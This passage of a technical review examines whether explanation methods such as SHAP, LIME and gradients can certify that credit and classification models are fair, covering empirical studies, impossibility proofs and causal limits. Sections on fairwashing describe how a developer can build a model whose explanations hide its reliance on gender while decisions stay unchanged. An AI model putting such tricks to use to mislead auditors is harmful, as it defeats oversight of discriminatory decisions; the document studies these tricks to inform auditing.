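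SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum, but both were often close to guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on small tables are often nearly linear, so the slope at one point is a good guide to what happens further away. If so, the objection that trained models are simple is partly right, but the simplicity helps the gradient more than it helps SHAP.

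This is good evidence that the theorem applies beyond contrived cases. But the tasks concern small changes to one feature, which suits methods that use only inputs near the case being explained. The results also provide little evidence about discrimination, because Bilodeau and colleagues did not label any model as fair or unfair, or compare groups. They tested only non-categorical features, which would have excluded a column for sex or race. The spurious-features task also compares a feature's effect with other effects, so it could classify a feature as ignored by the network even though that feature changed the output.

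### Finding biased predictions

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether attributions reveal bias in language models that detect hate speech. They applied 16 variants of attribution methods to BERT and RoBERTa, two older text classifiers, and to three small chat models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. To measure how unfair a prediction was, they replaced the words that identified a race, gender or religion with words for another group, and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether predictions that changed more also had larger attributions on the identifying words.

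The best attribution methods detected unfair predictions well. When Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues flagged the half of one chat model's predictions with the largest gradients on racial words, average unfairness on a scale of 0 to 100 was 5.02 for the flagged half and 0.09 for the rest. Within each combination of group and predicted class, the correlation between the flag and unfairness was a modest 0.19. Even so, the flag did better than a language model with 120 billion parameters that was asked to judge which predictions were biased.

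Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues single out occlusion, which removes a word and records the change in output, and several methods that use the overall size of a gradient-based attribution and ignore its sign. Variants that needed the correct sign did considerably worse. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are not among the methods singled out. Occlusion's success is unsurprising, since removing the word "Muslim" is nearly the same experiment as replacing it with "Christian". These results are therefore compatible with those of Bilodeau and colleagues, where methods that stay close to the case being explained also did better.

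Attributions did much worse in a second test of individual decisions. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) used census data in which a high income stood in for being selected for a job. A decision counted as biased if it changed when the person's sex, race and age group were set to those of the advantaged groups. Barach first ranked decisions by the fraction of the total attribution that went to protected features. The AUC, here the probability that a biased decision ranks above an unbiased one, was 0.265, well below the 0.5 expected from random ranking. Ranking decisions by how far the score moved when the protected features changed gave an AUC of 0.963.

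The second number is less impressive than it looks, because the method is almost the same as the definition of a biased decision. The first is more informative. A person far below the cut-off can have a large share for race and still have no chance of a different outcome, while a small share can decide the outcome for someone close to it. The shares did contain information about bias, since reversing the ranking would raise the AUC from 0.265 to 0.735, but an auditor who treats a large share for race as a warning sign would be reading them backwards.

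### Choosing the fairer model

Certifying a model requires judging it as a whole, and here the language-model results were less favourable to attributions. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues took several versions of each model, most of them altered to reduce bias, and ranked them by their average attribution to identifying words. They then compared this ranking with the versions' average unfairness on new text. No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness directly on a separate sample, which ranked the chat model versions perfectly. Direct measurement also often took less computation, and the researchers recommend against choosing models by their attributions.

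They suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how a model distributes its attributions. A larger attribution can then indicate a more biased prediction within one model without indicating that the model is more biased than another. An auditor who wants to limit the share of attribution given to a protected attribute therefore faces a problem, since the same share may mean different things in different models. For differences in error rates between groups, neither attributions nor direct measurement on the separate sample predicted the ranking on new text better than chance, so not every failure in the experiment can be attributed to the explanations.

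The experiment also tested models trained to have smaller attributions on identifying words. Occlusion and most methods based on gradient size remained effective at detecting bias in these models, but methods based on attention weights became much worse. Earlier research has shown that developers can also deliberately hide a model's use of protected attributes from explanations. It is unknown whether the favourable results extend to the most capable language models. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues left out models that reason before they answer, because these models' attributions pointed mainly to the reasoning and not to the input.

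### Consumer credit

The largest field test is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), by the research nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. They gave the same credit models to companies that sell explanation software, and also tested some open-source tools. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features, all trained on American credit records from 2009 to 2017. Each tool had to identify the ten features that contributed most to the difference between minority applicants and others.

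Blattner and colleagues tested the features that the tools identified in two ways. First, they resampled the applicants so that one of these features had the same distribution in both groups, and measured how far the disparity fell. Second, they kept the original applicants and changed all ten identified features in the direction that should help the minority group. They repeated both tests with randomly chosen features. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a tool's features reduced the disparity in approval rates more than the random ones did.

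| Type of tool | Resampling, one named feature | Resampling, three named features | Changing ten named features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses SHAP | 98% | 83% | 55% |
| Uses LIME or permutation importance | 88% | 94% | 63% |
| Uses no measure of a feature's importance to the model | 19% | 38% | 33% |

The resampling results are the best evidence that attributions are a useful guide to group disparities. Equalising a single feature identified by a SHAP-based tool raised the ratio of the minority group's approval rate to the other group's by an average of 0.17. Tools that ignored how important features were to the model mostly did worse than choosing a feature at random. However, attributions were only partly responsible for the improvement, because the successful tools also used data on which features differed between the groups. Six tools used SHAP and only two used alternatives, so the table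 does not show which attribution method is best.

The last column shows weaker results. When Blattner and colleagues changed the named features directly, the disparity in approvals fell in only 41% of cases for the SHAP-based tools, though the gap in average predicted risk fell in 86%. Resampling applicants by their number of bankruptcies also changes their other debts and missed payments, whereas editing the bankruptcy count changes nothing else. A tool can therefore name a feature that tracks the disparity without finding the feature the model relies on to produce it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds that retraining a model can change which of two correlated features ranks higher.

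Lenders want to know what drives a disparity so that they can reduce it. Two of the companies recommended dropping the features their tools had identified as drivers. This did not make the models significantly fairer, and it often made their predictions much worse. Automated searches that accounted for fairness during training did better.

A more basic limitation for certification is that all the study's models had fairly large disparities, so it could not test whether the tools would pass a fair model or wrongly flag it. The study also had no known correct list of features to check the tools' results against.

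An ordinary trained model can also show a large disparity when the protected attribute has a low share of the attribution. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which introduces a tool for finding bias in neural networks, reports a SHAP importance of only 0.010 for race in a network trained on census data to predict high incomes. Yet the rate of favourable predictions for one racial group was only 0.564 times the rate for the other. The paper attributes this disparity to proxies, but it is not much larger than the disparity in the data. By Barach's count, 15.3% of non-white people in the dataset had high incomes, compared with 25.4% of white people, a ratio of 0.60. The network may hardly have used race directly, as the low SHAP importance suggests.

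### Explanations that fit one group better than another

An explanation can also be accurate on average but poor for a particular group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this for explanations that imitate a model with a simpler one, as LIME does. They compared fidelity, defined as how closely the simpler model's predictions match the original's, between groups in data on incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants.

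The gaps in fidelity were sometimes large. When LIME explained a neural network trained on the law-student data, its fidelity for the racial group where it was lowest was 21.4 percentage points below the average. On the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. On the patient and defendant data, the gaps were below 3 points. Gaps were also small when the model was a logistic regression, which a linear explanation can approximate more easily. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

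Whether such a gap hides discrimination depends on the direction of the errors. Let s(x) be the simpler model's output, f(x) the original's, and e(x) = s(x) − f(x) the error. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives the theorem that Balagopalan and colleagues prove:

gap in s − gap in f = E[e | A = 0] − E[e | A = 1]

Suppose the original model favours group 0 by 0.1, and the explanation is too low by 0.05 on average in group 0 and too high by 0.05 in group 1. The explanation then shows no gap. If the errors cancel out within each group, the explanation shows the gap correctly, even if it is wrong about many individuals. This is roughly what happened with the income data. Despite the 20.6-point difference in fidelity, the average errors for men and women differed by only 0.8 points, which is small compared with the model's demographic parity gap of 16 to 17 points. The explanations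 were a poor guide to individual decisions for one sex, but they would not have hidden the disparity between the sexes.

Balagopalan and colleagues found no fidelity gaps when SHAP used all the features, which its completeness property guarantees. This is only weakly reassuring, because the explanation for the high earner whose group penalty cancelled to zero also has perfect fidelity. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanation to fewer features, as people often do to make explanations readable.

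Training the explanations to do better on the cases they got wrong reduced LIME's gaps on three of the four datasets but did not remove them. Unbiased training data may not be enough either. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini and Erdogan (2025) tested widely used attribution methods on five language models and three tasks, and found significant differences by gender in how faithfully the attributions reflected the model. The differences persisted even when the models' training data were particularly unbiased.

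## Can two models agree on all real cases while only one of them is fair?

The negative results so far have concerned particular methods or particular sets of trained models. Popoola and Sheppard argue more broadly that no explanation method can certify that a model is fair if it works only by giving the model inputs and observing its outputs, as SHAP and LIME do. For any such method, they argue, some fair model and some unfair model will receive the same explanations. For SHAP, their argument works only if the auditor examines different inputs from the ones the model receives in real use.

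### The broadest claim

Popoola and Sheppard define fairness as conditional invariance, introduced earlier, which requires that among people with the same task-relevant features, the mix of explanations be the same in every group. The task-relevant features exclude the protected attribute and its proxies. If they are income and debt, two applicants who match on both may still receive different explanations, for instance because they live in different districts.

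Proposition 1 of their survey states that for any method E with this kind of access, there are two models, f_fair and f_unfair, whose explanations have the same distribution even though f_fair satisfies conditional invariance and f_unfair violates it.

The proof sketch introduces a third model, g. It gives the same outputs as f_unfair for the deployment population, the people about whom the model makes real decisions, and the same outputs as f_fair on the inputs that the explanation method queries. The explanation depends only on the outputs for those queried inputs, so it is the same for g as for f_fair, even though real people receive the decisions of f_unfair.

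Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no better algorithm could solve the problem, and that an auditor who relies on explanations alone gets "a lower bound on procedural fairness, never a certificate". Even "lower bound" seems too strong, because passing the audit doesn't guarantee any minimum level of fairness if an unfair model can produce the explanations of a fair one.

### Every explained applicant is also a query

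The objections below are original analysis, not a published critique. They rely only on the definition of conditional invariance and the SHAP formula.

Conditional invariance is a condition on explanations, so if two models receive the same explanation for every person, either both satisfy it or both violate it. In that case, the proposition's f_fair and f_unfair cannot exist. The proposition avoids this contradiction only because it requires the same overall distribution of explanations, not the same explanation for each person.

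That version is easy to satisfy, even when the auditor sees every real applicant. Suppose two lenders score people by location alone, and applicants are spread evenly from east to west across a city. As before, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in the eastern half, and each group is spread evenly within each half. One lender approves everyone in the western half. The other approves everyone in the central half, which covers equal parts of the east and the west. Both approve 50% of applicants, so in both cases SHAP gives location a share of +0.5 for half of all applicants and −0.5 for the rest.

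The overall distribution of explanations is therefore the same, but the lender who prefers the west approves 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, while the lender who prefers the center approves 50% of each. If there are no task-relevant features, only the lender who prefers the center satisfies conditional invariance. So the proposition is true of SHAP as stated, but the only auditor it defeats is one who pools all the explanations and throws away the group labels. (It can't be true of literally every method. If a method gives everyone the same explanation, every model satisfies conditional invariance and there is no f_unfair.)

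The proof sketch aims at something stronger, since it has the method return the same explanation at each queried input. For SHAP, this runs into a difficulty. One term in the Shapley formula is v(F), the model's output when every feature takes the applicant's own value. SHAP therefore always queries the model at the features of the person whose score it explains, and the sketch makes these demands on g:

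| Input | Output that g must give |
|---|---|
| An applicant whose score the auditor explains | The output of f_fair |
| An artificial input that SHAP makes by combining two people | The output of f_fair |
| A member of the deployment population | The output of f_unfair |

If the auditor explains the scores of the deployment population, the top and bottom rows concern the same people, so f_fair and f_unfair must give the same output for each of them and therefore have the same demographic parity gap. The two models can differ only on the artificial inputs in the middle row or on inputs that nobody queries.

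Checking whether two models agree on a random sample of real applicants is almost as good as checking the whole population. Suppose f_fair and f_unfair disagree about more than 1% of the deployment population. If the auditor draws 1,000 people from it at random after both models are fixed, the chance that the models agree about all of them is below 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the models disagree about at most 1% of people, and the two groups are equally large, the gap in acceptance rates between the groups differs by at most 2 percentage points from one model to the other.

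The argument therefore holds only if the audited people do not represent the deployment population. This could realistically happen if, for example, the lender chooses the records or the auditor uses an old dataset. But the problem is then the choice of people, which would mislead an auditor who counted approvals as much as one who computed SHAP values.

### What can still differ

If two models give the same output for every member of the deployment population, whether one can be fair and the other unfair depends on the definition of fairness.

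| Notion of fairness | Can two such models differ? |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | No |
| Counterfactual fairness | Only if something influences both the protected attribute and the other features |
| Not using the protected attribute | Yes, if some combinations of features never occur |
| Conditional invariance of interventional SHAP values | Yes, if some combinations of features never occur |
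| The same internal reasoning for both groups | Yes |

Demographic parity and equalized odds depend only on real people's decisions, group labels and repayments, so agreement about real people settles them.

Two models can agree on all real cases even when only one of them uses the protected attribute. In the earlier example where the protected attribute is an exact copy of income, one model can score people by income and another by the protected attribute, and they will agree about everyone. If an auditor changes only the protected attribute, only the second model's score changes. But no applicant has the combination of values the auditor created, so the difference between the models never affects anyone's loan.

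Counterfactual fairness might seem to raise the same problem, since it concerns a version of the applicant who doesn't exist. But Kusner and colleagues stress that changing someone's group also changes whatever the group causes, and this often turns her into someone much like a real member of the other group. Suppose that nothing influences both the protected attribute and the other features. Background circumstances then have the same distribution in both groups, and it follows that

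X(A←0) given A = 1 has the same distribution as X given A = 0

where X(A←0) stands for the features an applicant would have had in group 0. Two models that agree about all the real members of group 0 therefore also agree about the members of group 1 as they would have been in group 0. The same holds in the other direction, so either both models are counterfactually fair or neither is. If the protected attribute determines income, for instance, changing it changes income too, and both models in the copy example give the applicant a different score.

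The conclusion can fail if the protected attribute and the prediction have a common cause. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) discusses a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and assumes that birthplace influences both a defendant's race and the score. Changing the defendant's race but keeping the birthplace may produce a combination that no real defendant has, and two models that agree on all real defendants may disagree on that combination.

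Two models can give every real applicant the same score while only one satisfies conditional invariance. Suppose that district, D, is an exact copy of group, A, with both coded 0 or 1, and that the groups are equally large. One lender scores people by income alone. Another adds 0.2A − 0.2D to the same score, which changes nothing for real applicants because A and D are always equal. For this second lender, interventional SHAP attributes +0.1 to group and −0.1 to district for everyone in group 1, with the signs reversed in group 0. The second lender therefore violates conditional invariance, because its explanations differ by group among people with the same income, while the first lender satisfies it.

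Here two models agree on all real cases, while only one of them counts as fair. But their explanations differ, so the auditor can tell them apart, which is the opposite of what the proposition claims. It is also hard to see whom the second lender has wronged, since it makes the same decisions as the first.

Two models can agree on every possible input and still differ in their internal reasoning, because two programs can compute the same function in different ways. If procedural fairness concerns the steps of the computation, Popoola and Sheppard are right that no query-based method can certify it. However, proving this does not require a model that behaves differently under audit, and their formal definition does not mention those steps.

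### Each person has only one value of the protected attribute

Popoola and Sheppard also give a causal reason for their conclusion. They argue that detecting unfairness requires comparing the explanation a person receives with the one she would have received in another group, but each person appears in the data in only one group. They infer that no amount of data could show that conditional invariance holds.

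This does not fit their own definition. Conditional invariance compares different people with the same task-relevant features, so an auditor can estimate both groups' distributions from ordinary records if enough people in each group have those features. She may need causal knowledge to decide which features are proxies, but not to make the comparison.

The causal point does apply to counterfactual fairness. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) contains a proof that, whenever the protected attribute affects the outcome partly through other features, nobody can compute the quantities behind counterfactual fairness from observational data alone. This is so even if the auditor knows exactly which variables influence which. An example in the same work concerns a company that pays

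salary = X + W + noise

where X is 1 for men and 0 for women, and W is performance. Two accounts of how performance arises fit the company's data equally well. U is a background trait whose distribution is symmetric around zero.

| | Performance of women | Performance of men |
|---|---|---|
| The trait helps both sexes | U | U − 1 |
| The trait helps women and hurts men | U | −U − 1 |

Because U and −U have the same distribution, both accounts predict the same records. Suppose a man's performance is 0.5 and his salary, ignoring noise, is 1.5. If the trait helps both sexes, his U must be 1.5, and as a woman he would have performed at 1.5 and earned 1.5, the same as he earns now. If the trait hurts men, his U must be −1.5, and as a woman he would have performed at −1.5 and earned −1.5. The same salary rule is therefore counterfactually fair under the first account and unfair under the second.

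The auditor in this example knows the salary rule completely but lacks knowledge about people, so neither a better explanation of the rule nor access to the code would help her. Popoola and Sheppard concede that even inspecting a model's weights does not solve the problem without causal assumptions. It is therefore misleading to count this as a weakness of post-hoc explanations in particular.

The example also shows that a rule can be counterfactually fair but procedurally unfair. The company pays men 1 more than women for the same performance, which is procedurally unfair. If the trait helps both sexes, women's better performance exactly offsets this penalty, so the rule still passes the counterfactual test.

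Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, prove a related result for a criterion that does not require individual counterfactuals. They call a feature "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. For example, a study of Berkeley admissions found that women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone might accept department choice as a resolving feature. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if the protected attribute influences it along a causal path that contains no resolving feature.

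Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, in general, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of group, features, outcomes and predictions can determine whether even the most accurate possible predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof gives a causal interpretation to two scenarios from Hardt, Price and Srebro that produce identical statistics. It requires some variables to be statistically independent even though the causal diagram connects them. An auditor who rules out such coincidences can sometimes tell from data whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that these coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors.

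Data can still limit how unfair a model might be. Suppose a lender approves exactly the high earners, group membership affects income, and no third factor influences both. High earners make up 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. If the members of group 1 had belonged to group 0, 70% of them would have been high earners. At most 40 of those 70 percentage points can come from people who already have high incomes, so at least 30 must come from the 60% whom the lender refused. At least half of the refused applicants in group 1, and possibly all of them, would therefore have been approved if they had belonged to group 0. The data are enough to prove that this lender violates counterfactual fairness.

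If half of each group has a high income, the same calculation gives a range from none of the refused applicants to all of them. The lender satisfies demographic parity, but its records fit both a perfectly fair model and an extremely unfair one. A further assumption can narrow the range to a single value. If belonging to group 0 never lowers anyone's income, exactly half of the refused applicants would have been approved in the unequal case and none in the equal case. *Causal Fairness Analysis* mentions such assumptions, known as monotonicity, as one way around its negative result.

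Rho and colleagues have automated such calculations for categorical data. Their method finds the causal diagrams that are compatible with the data, discards those that contradict background knowledge, and samples values of the fairness measure that fit the remaining diagrams to produce an interval. They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Changing a defendant's race to African-American raised the score through a "spurious" effect, which comes from shared causes and not from race itself, while changing age from young to old lowered the score directly. These findings depend on the list of diagrams, and if an auditor discards the true diagram, the interval may not contain the true value.

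### What the data leave undetermined

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general theorem about how much of a model's gradient the data determine. The theorem uses no axioms about explanations and does not involve groups. Popoola and Sheppard build on it but describe it in two incompatible ways, neither quite right. In their introduction, they credit it with showing that no "axiomatic" explanation method can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. Later they write that it offers specific constructions "rather than a universal impossibility theorem".

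Suppose a model has D input features, but real data lie on a surface with only d dimensions. For example, small images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, but almost all combinations of pixel values look like static. The model's outputs on real data determine how its output changes along the surface, but not how it changes in the other D − d directions, where there are no data.

The copy example is the simplest case, with D = 2 and d = 1. All linear models w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ whose weights sum to 1 agree on every real person's score, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal. A model's gradient is (w₁, w₂), which could be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (2, −1). The data determine only the sum of the weights, not how it is split between income and the protected attribute.

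For the general theorem, let t(x) be any target explanation one cares to name. Anders and colleagues prove that for every model there is another that gives the same output everywhere on the data surface, and whose explanation h(x) satisfies

(1/D) × Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − tᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

at every point of the surface. The proof has two parts. In the D − d directions that leave the surface, the second model's gradient can equal the target exactly, so these directions contribute no error. In the d directions along the surface, the gradient is fixed. Anders and colleagues rescale all explanations and targets to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each of these directions contributes a squared error of at most 1. The total is at most d, and dividing by D gives the bound.

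The theorem assumes that the model's derivatives are bounded and that d is much smaller than D. It covers the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through a network's layers and divides it among the units that contributed to it. The theory covers Integrated Gradients only for logistic regression on a flat surface, and it doesn't cover SHAP.

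Anders and colleagues included Integrated Gradients in their experiments with image classifiers. For each explanation method they tested, they found pairs of networks with nearly the same outputs but very different explanations. The two networks' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on all three datasets. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond the methods covered by the proof, at least for images.

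The bound is much weaker for the small tables common in lending. Anders and colleagues used 30 dimensions to estimate the surface for handwritten digits, so d/D = 30/784, or about 0.04. If a lender's table has ten features and real applicants vary freely in nine directions, d/D is 0.9. An all-zero explanation is within 0.25 of every possible target, so a bound of 0.9 is no restriction. For models with hundreds of overlapping credit variables, d/D falls somewhere in between.

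The bound may not hold when errors are measured feature by feature, because the proof measures them along and across the surface, and these directions need not line up with the input features. In the copy example, suppose a model has the gradient (½, ½) and the target is (−½, −½). Every linear model that agrees with it on the data has weights that sum to 1, and the closest of these to the target is (½, ½). The mean squared error is 1, although d/D is only ½. Nonlinear models do no better, because their two slopes must also sum to 1 at every real data point. Even where the bound holds, it limits only the average error over all features, so it doesn't establish that the number for the protected attribute can take any particular value.

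### Same decisions, different explanations

The theorem also concerns a different kind of pair from Proposition 1, which requires two models that differ in fairness but have the same explanation. The theorem shows that models with the same behavior can have different explanations. Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated bank whose model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. A second model produces the same outputs, but its explanations highlight financial features instead of gender. Both models reject the same women, so they are equally unfair by any measure of outcomes.

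If the theorem's target is a fair model's explanation, something like the proposition follows. There is then a model that makes the same decisions about real people as the unfair model but has an explanation close to the fair model's. This is the best support for the broad claim because it doesn't require the auditor to look at the wrong people. The objection based on v(F) doesn't apply either, since gradients, unlike SHAP values, don't have to account for the score.

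The two models' gradients match only approximately. If two models had exactly the same gradient at every point of a connected data surface, their outputs on it could differ only by a constant. The approximate match deceives only an auditor who looks at the gradient and ignores the decisions.

### Projecting explanations onto the data

Anders and colleagues propose a remedy that follows directly from the theorem: discard the part of the gradient that points away from the data surface and keep only the part along it. Any two models that agree on the data then receive identical explanations. In the copy example, the projection replaces (w₁, w₂) with

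( (w₁ + w₂)/2, (w₁ + w₂)/2 )

so every model whose weights sum to 1 gets (½, ½).

Conditional SHAP also splits the credit evenly in this example. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that conditional SHAP evaluates the model only on inputs that could occur, so it too gives the same explanation to any two models that agree on the data. With interventional SHAP, a model that matches the true function on all real data can get very different shares from that function if the two differ elsewhere, as *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out.

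Frye and colleagues show that this can cause errors in models that nobody has tampered with. They simulated data with 20 features that normally all lie close to the same value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest, and a model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest shares to those five features. Interventional SHAP failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. The interventional calculation kept producing outliers of its own, because combining the features of two ordinary cases often creates one.

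Projection requires the auditor to estimate the data surface, and her explanations are only as good as that estimate. For handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues could fit a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbors. A set of small color photographs was too sparse for this, so they had to train additional neural networks, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. For Integrated Gradients, the guarantee holds only if the whole line from the baseline to the input lies on the surface, which they cannot ensure in practice. When they trained networks specifically to change the projected explanations, those explanations still changed, though much less than unprojected ones.

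With a projected explanation, an auditor also cannot determine whether a model uses income or the protected attribute when the two always coincide. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage because they see no reason for an explanation to change when the model's treatment of real people stays the same. For example, if a lender replaces gender with a formula that computes it from other features, the model no longer takes gender as an input but treats real women exactly as before. This argument is persuasive if the auditor cares about how the model treats real people, but a projected explanation doesn't help her if the law or the lender's own policy forbids using the attribute as an input.

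Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its conditional SHAP values come to depend only on how well each feature predicts the outcome in the population. If a lender's model predicted repayment as well as possible, its conditional SHAP values would therefore reflect only the applicants and their repayments, and would be the same whatever formula the lender used.

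## What happens when a proxy is correlated with a legitimate feature?

A lender's records often contain a proxy, such as district, that is strongly correlated with income but rarely an exact copy of it. A model that relies more on district can be almost as accurate as one that relies more on income, so chance may determine which one training produces. *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, proves that no fixed ranking of such features by importance can be right for every model that training might produce. It concludes that using SHAP to audit a model for proxy discrimination amounts to flipping a coin. The theorem is correct, but the chance it identifies affects which model the lender gets, and an audit can still describe that model correctly.

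### Three properties of a ranking

The theorem concerns a feature's importance across all applicants, not its share in one applicant's score. Feature j has importance φⱼ(f) in model f, measured, for example, by its average absolute SHAP value. A ranking is faithful to f if it puts feature j above feature k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f). It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness axiom, which concerns the sum of the attributions.

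A class of models has the Rashomon property if, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model in the class gives j more importance than k and another does the reverse. The property matters when the two models predict about equally well, since otherwise the lender would pick the better one.

For example, let x₁ measure the prosperity of an applicant's district and x₂ her income. Both are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best possible prediction is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and two training runs produce

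f = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂

f′ = 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂

Each model differs from the best prediction by 0.1(x₁ − x₂), which adds 0.002 to its mean squared error. This is tiny compared with the variance of the scores, which is about 0.95. But the mean absolute interventional SHAP value in f is 0.48 for district and 0.32 for income, and the two values are swapped in f′.

Suppose a ranking is faithful to both models, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two features first, say district, and because it is stable, it does so for both f and f′. But f′ gives income more importance, so the ranking is not faithful to f′. If it puts income first instead, it is not faithful to f, for the same reason.

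The argument does not need completeness. A ranking faithful to f must put district above income, a ranking faithful to f′ must do the opposite, and a ranking that ties them is faithful to neither. Completeness matters only under a weaker notion of faithfulness, which allows ties but not reversals of a model's order. A tie is then faithful to both models, and Caraker and colleagues recommend this solution. They also concede that it is "trivially impossible" for one fixed ranking to agree with models that disagree. The interesting question is how often training produces such models.

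### Why retraining changes the order

Suppose that swapping everyone's values for district and income would leave the population's distribution of features and repayment unchanged. Swapping the two features in any model then gives another model that predicts equally well, with their importances swapped. A training procedure that treats the two features alike is equally likely to produce either model. So unless the importances tie, each feature has a probability of ½ of ranking above the other.

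Gradient boosting, a common way to build credit models, adds another mechanism. It trains a sequence of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree splits on district, it uses up much of the signal that district shares with income, so later trees gain less from splitting on income. Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for how much more important the first feature becomes, 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is 5.3. The effect also appeared in their simulations, but it was much smaller than the formula predicts, with models using the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the others, depending on the depth of the trees.

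A random forest trains its trees independently, so the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The order can still easily change, because the two numbers are nearly equal.

Caraker and his co-authors checked their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. The impossibility theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but the results about particular methods need more assumptions. Showing that gradient boosting is subject to the theorem takes four axioms, the 1/(1 − ρ²) ratio takes nine, and the convergence of the averaging remedy described below takes sixteen. The code repository for *The Attribution Impossibility* lists only six axioms because most of the others are now definitions, but the trees in the proofs are still idealised. For example, the proofs assume that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split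 on it. In tests on medical data, the ratio between the two was not constant. It varied by 35% of its average for trees with one split and by 66% for deeper trees.

### An audit that flags the proxy half the time

The fairness corollary concerns an auditor who flags a proxy if it is more important than a legitimate feature. According to Caraker and colleagues, if the two features are correlated and about equally important, an audit of one trained model flags the proxy with probability ½, plus or minus an error term. Two auditors who examine separately trained models then reach opposite conclusions with probability 2 × ½ × ½ = ½.

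The symmetry argument supports this figure when the two features are interchangeable. As worded, however, the corollary covers features that are far from interchangeable. Let Δ be the average difference in importance across retrained models, and σ the standard deviation of that difference. The same paper gives the probability that a model reverses the usual order as approximately

Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is ½ when Δ = 0, but 16% when Δ = σ and 2.5% when Δ = 1.96σ. At the conventional 5% significance level, the corollary's condition allows any difference below 1.96σ, so the true probability of flagging the proxy could be close to 3% or 97%. The error term cannot make up the difference in any useful way, since the bound given for it is never below 0.47. What holds is that the probability is near ½ when Δ is small compared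 with σ.

The Lean proof of the ½ figure assumes symmetry and no ties. The paper also argues that ties practically never happen, but calls this argument informal.

Caraker and colleagues extend the result to several protected attributes and calculate that an audit of three proxies has a ⅛ probability of getting all of them right. This assumes that the three results are independent and that each has a right answer. But if two features are equally important on average, neither ranks above the other for retrained models in general.

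### How large a difference settles the order?

The researchers simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and varied their true effects on the outcome to see how quickly the problem disappears when the features are not equally important. For each setting, they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a gradient boosting program. The flip rate in the table is the share of model pairs that rank the two features in opposite orders. How the 20 models split between the two orders can be calculated from this rate.

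| Difference between the effects | Flip rate, "marginal" SHAP | Flip rate, "interventional" SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 (12 models against 8) | 0.505 (12 against 8) |
| 0.10 | 0.479 (13 against 7) | 0.337 (16 against 4) |
| 0.20 | 0 (all agree) | 0 (all agree) |

The column names are the paper's labels for two settings of the SHAP software. They do not correspond to interventional and conditional SHAP, and the paper warns that the "interventional" setting does not exactly implement either conditional or causal SHAP. The experiment therefore cannot show whether conditional SHAP would be more stable.

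A separate proof shows that conditional SHAP has the same problem if the two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. Conditional SHAP gives each feature some credit for the information it carries about the other. In the district and income example, this brings the attributions in f closer together, from 0.48 and 0.32 to 0.44 and 0.41, but their order still reverses in f′.

Another table in the paper conflicts with this result. It gives a flip rate of 48% for the same correlation of 0.9 and the same difference of 0.20, and puts the point at which the order settles near 0.9 instead. If the true rate of reversal were about 7 in 20 models, the probability that all 20 would agree is 0.65²⁰, or about 0.0002, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The paper does not explain the conflict, and the repository gives the threshold as about 0.2.

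It is doubtful that any threshold could depend on the correlation alone. In a linear regression on n people, the variance of the estimated difference between two effects is at least

2s² / (n(1 − ρ))

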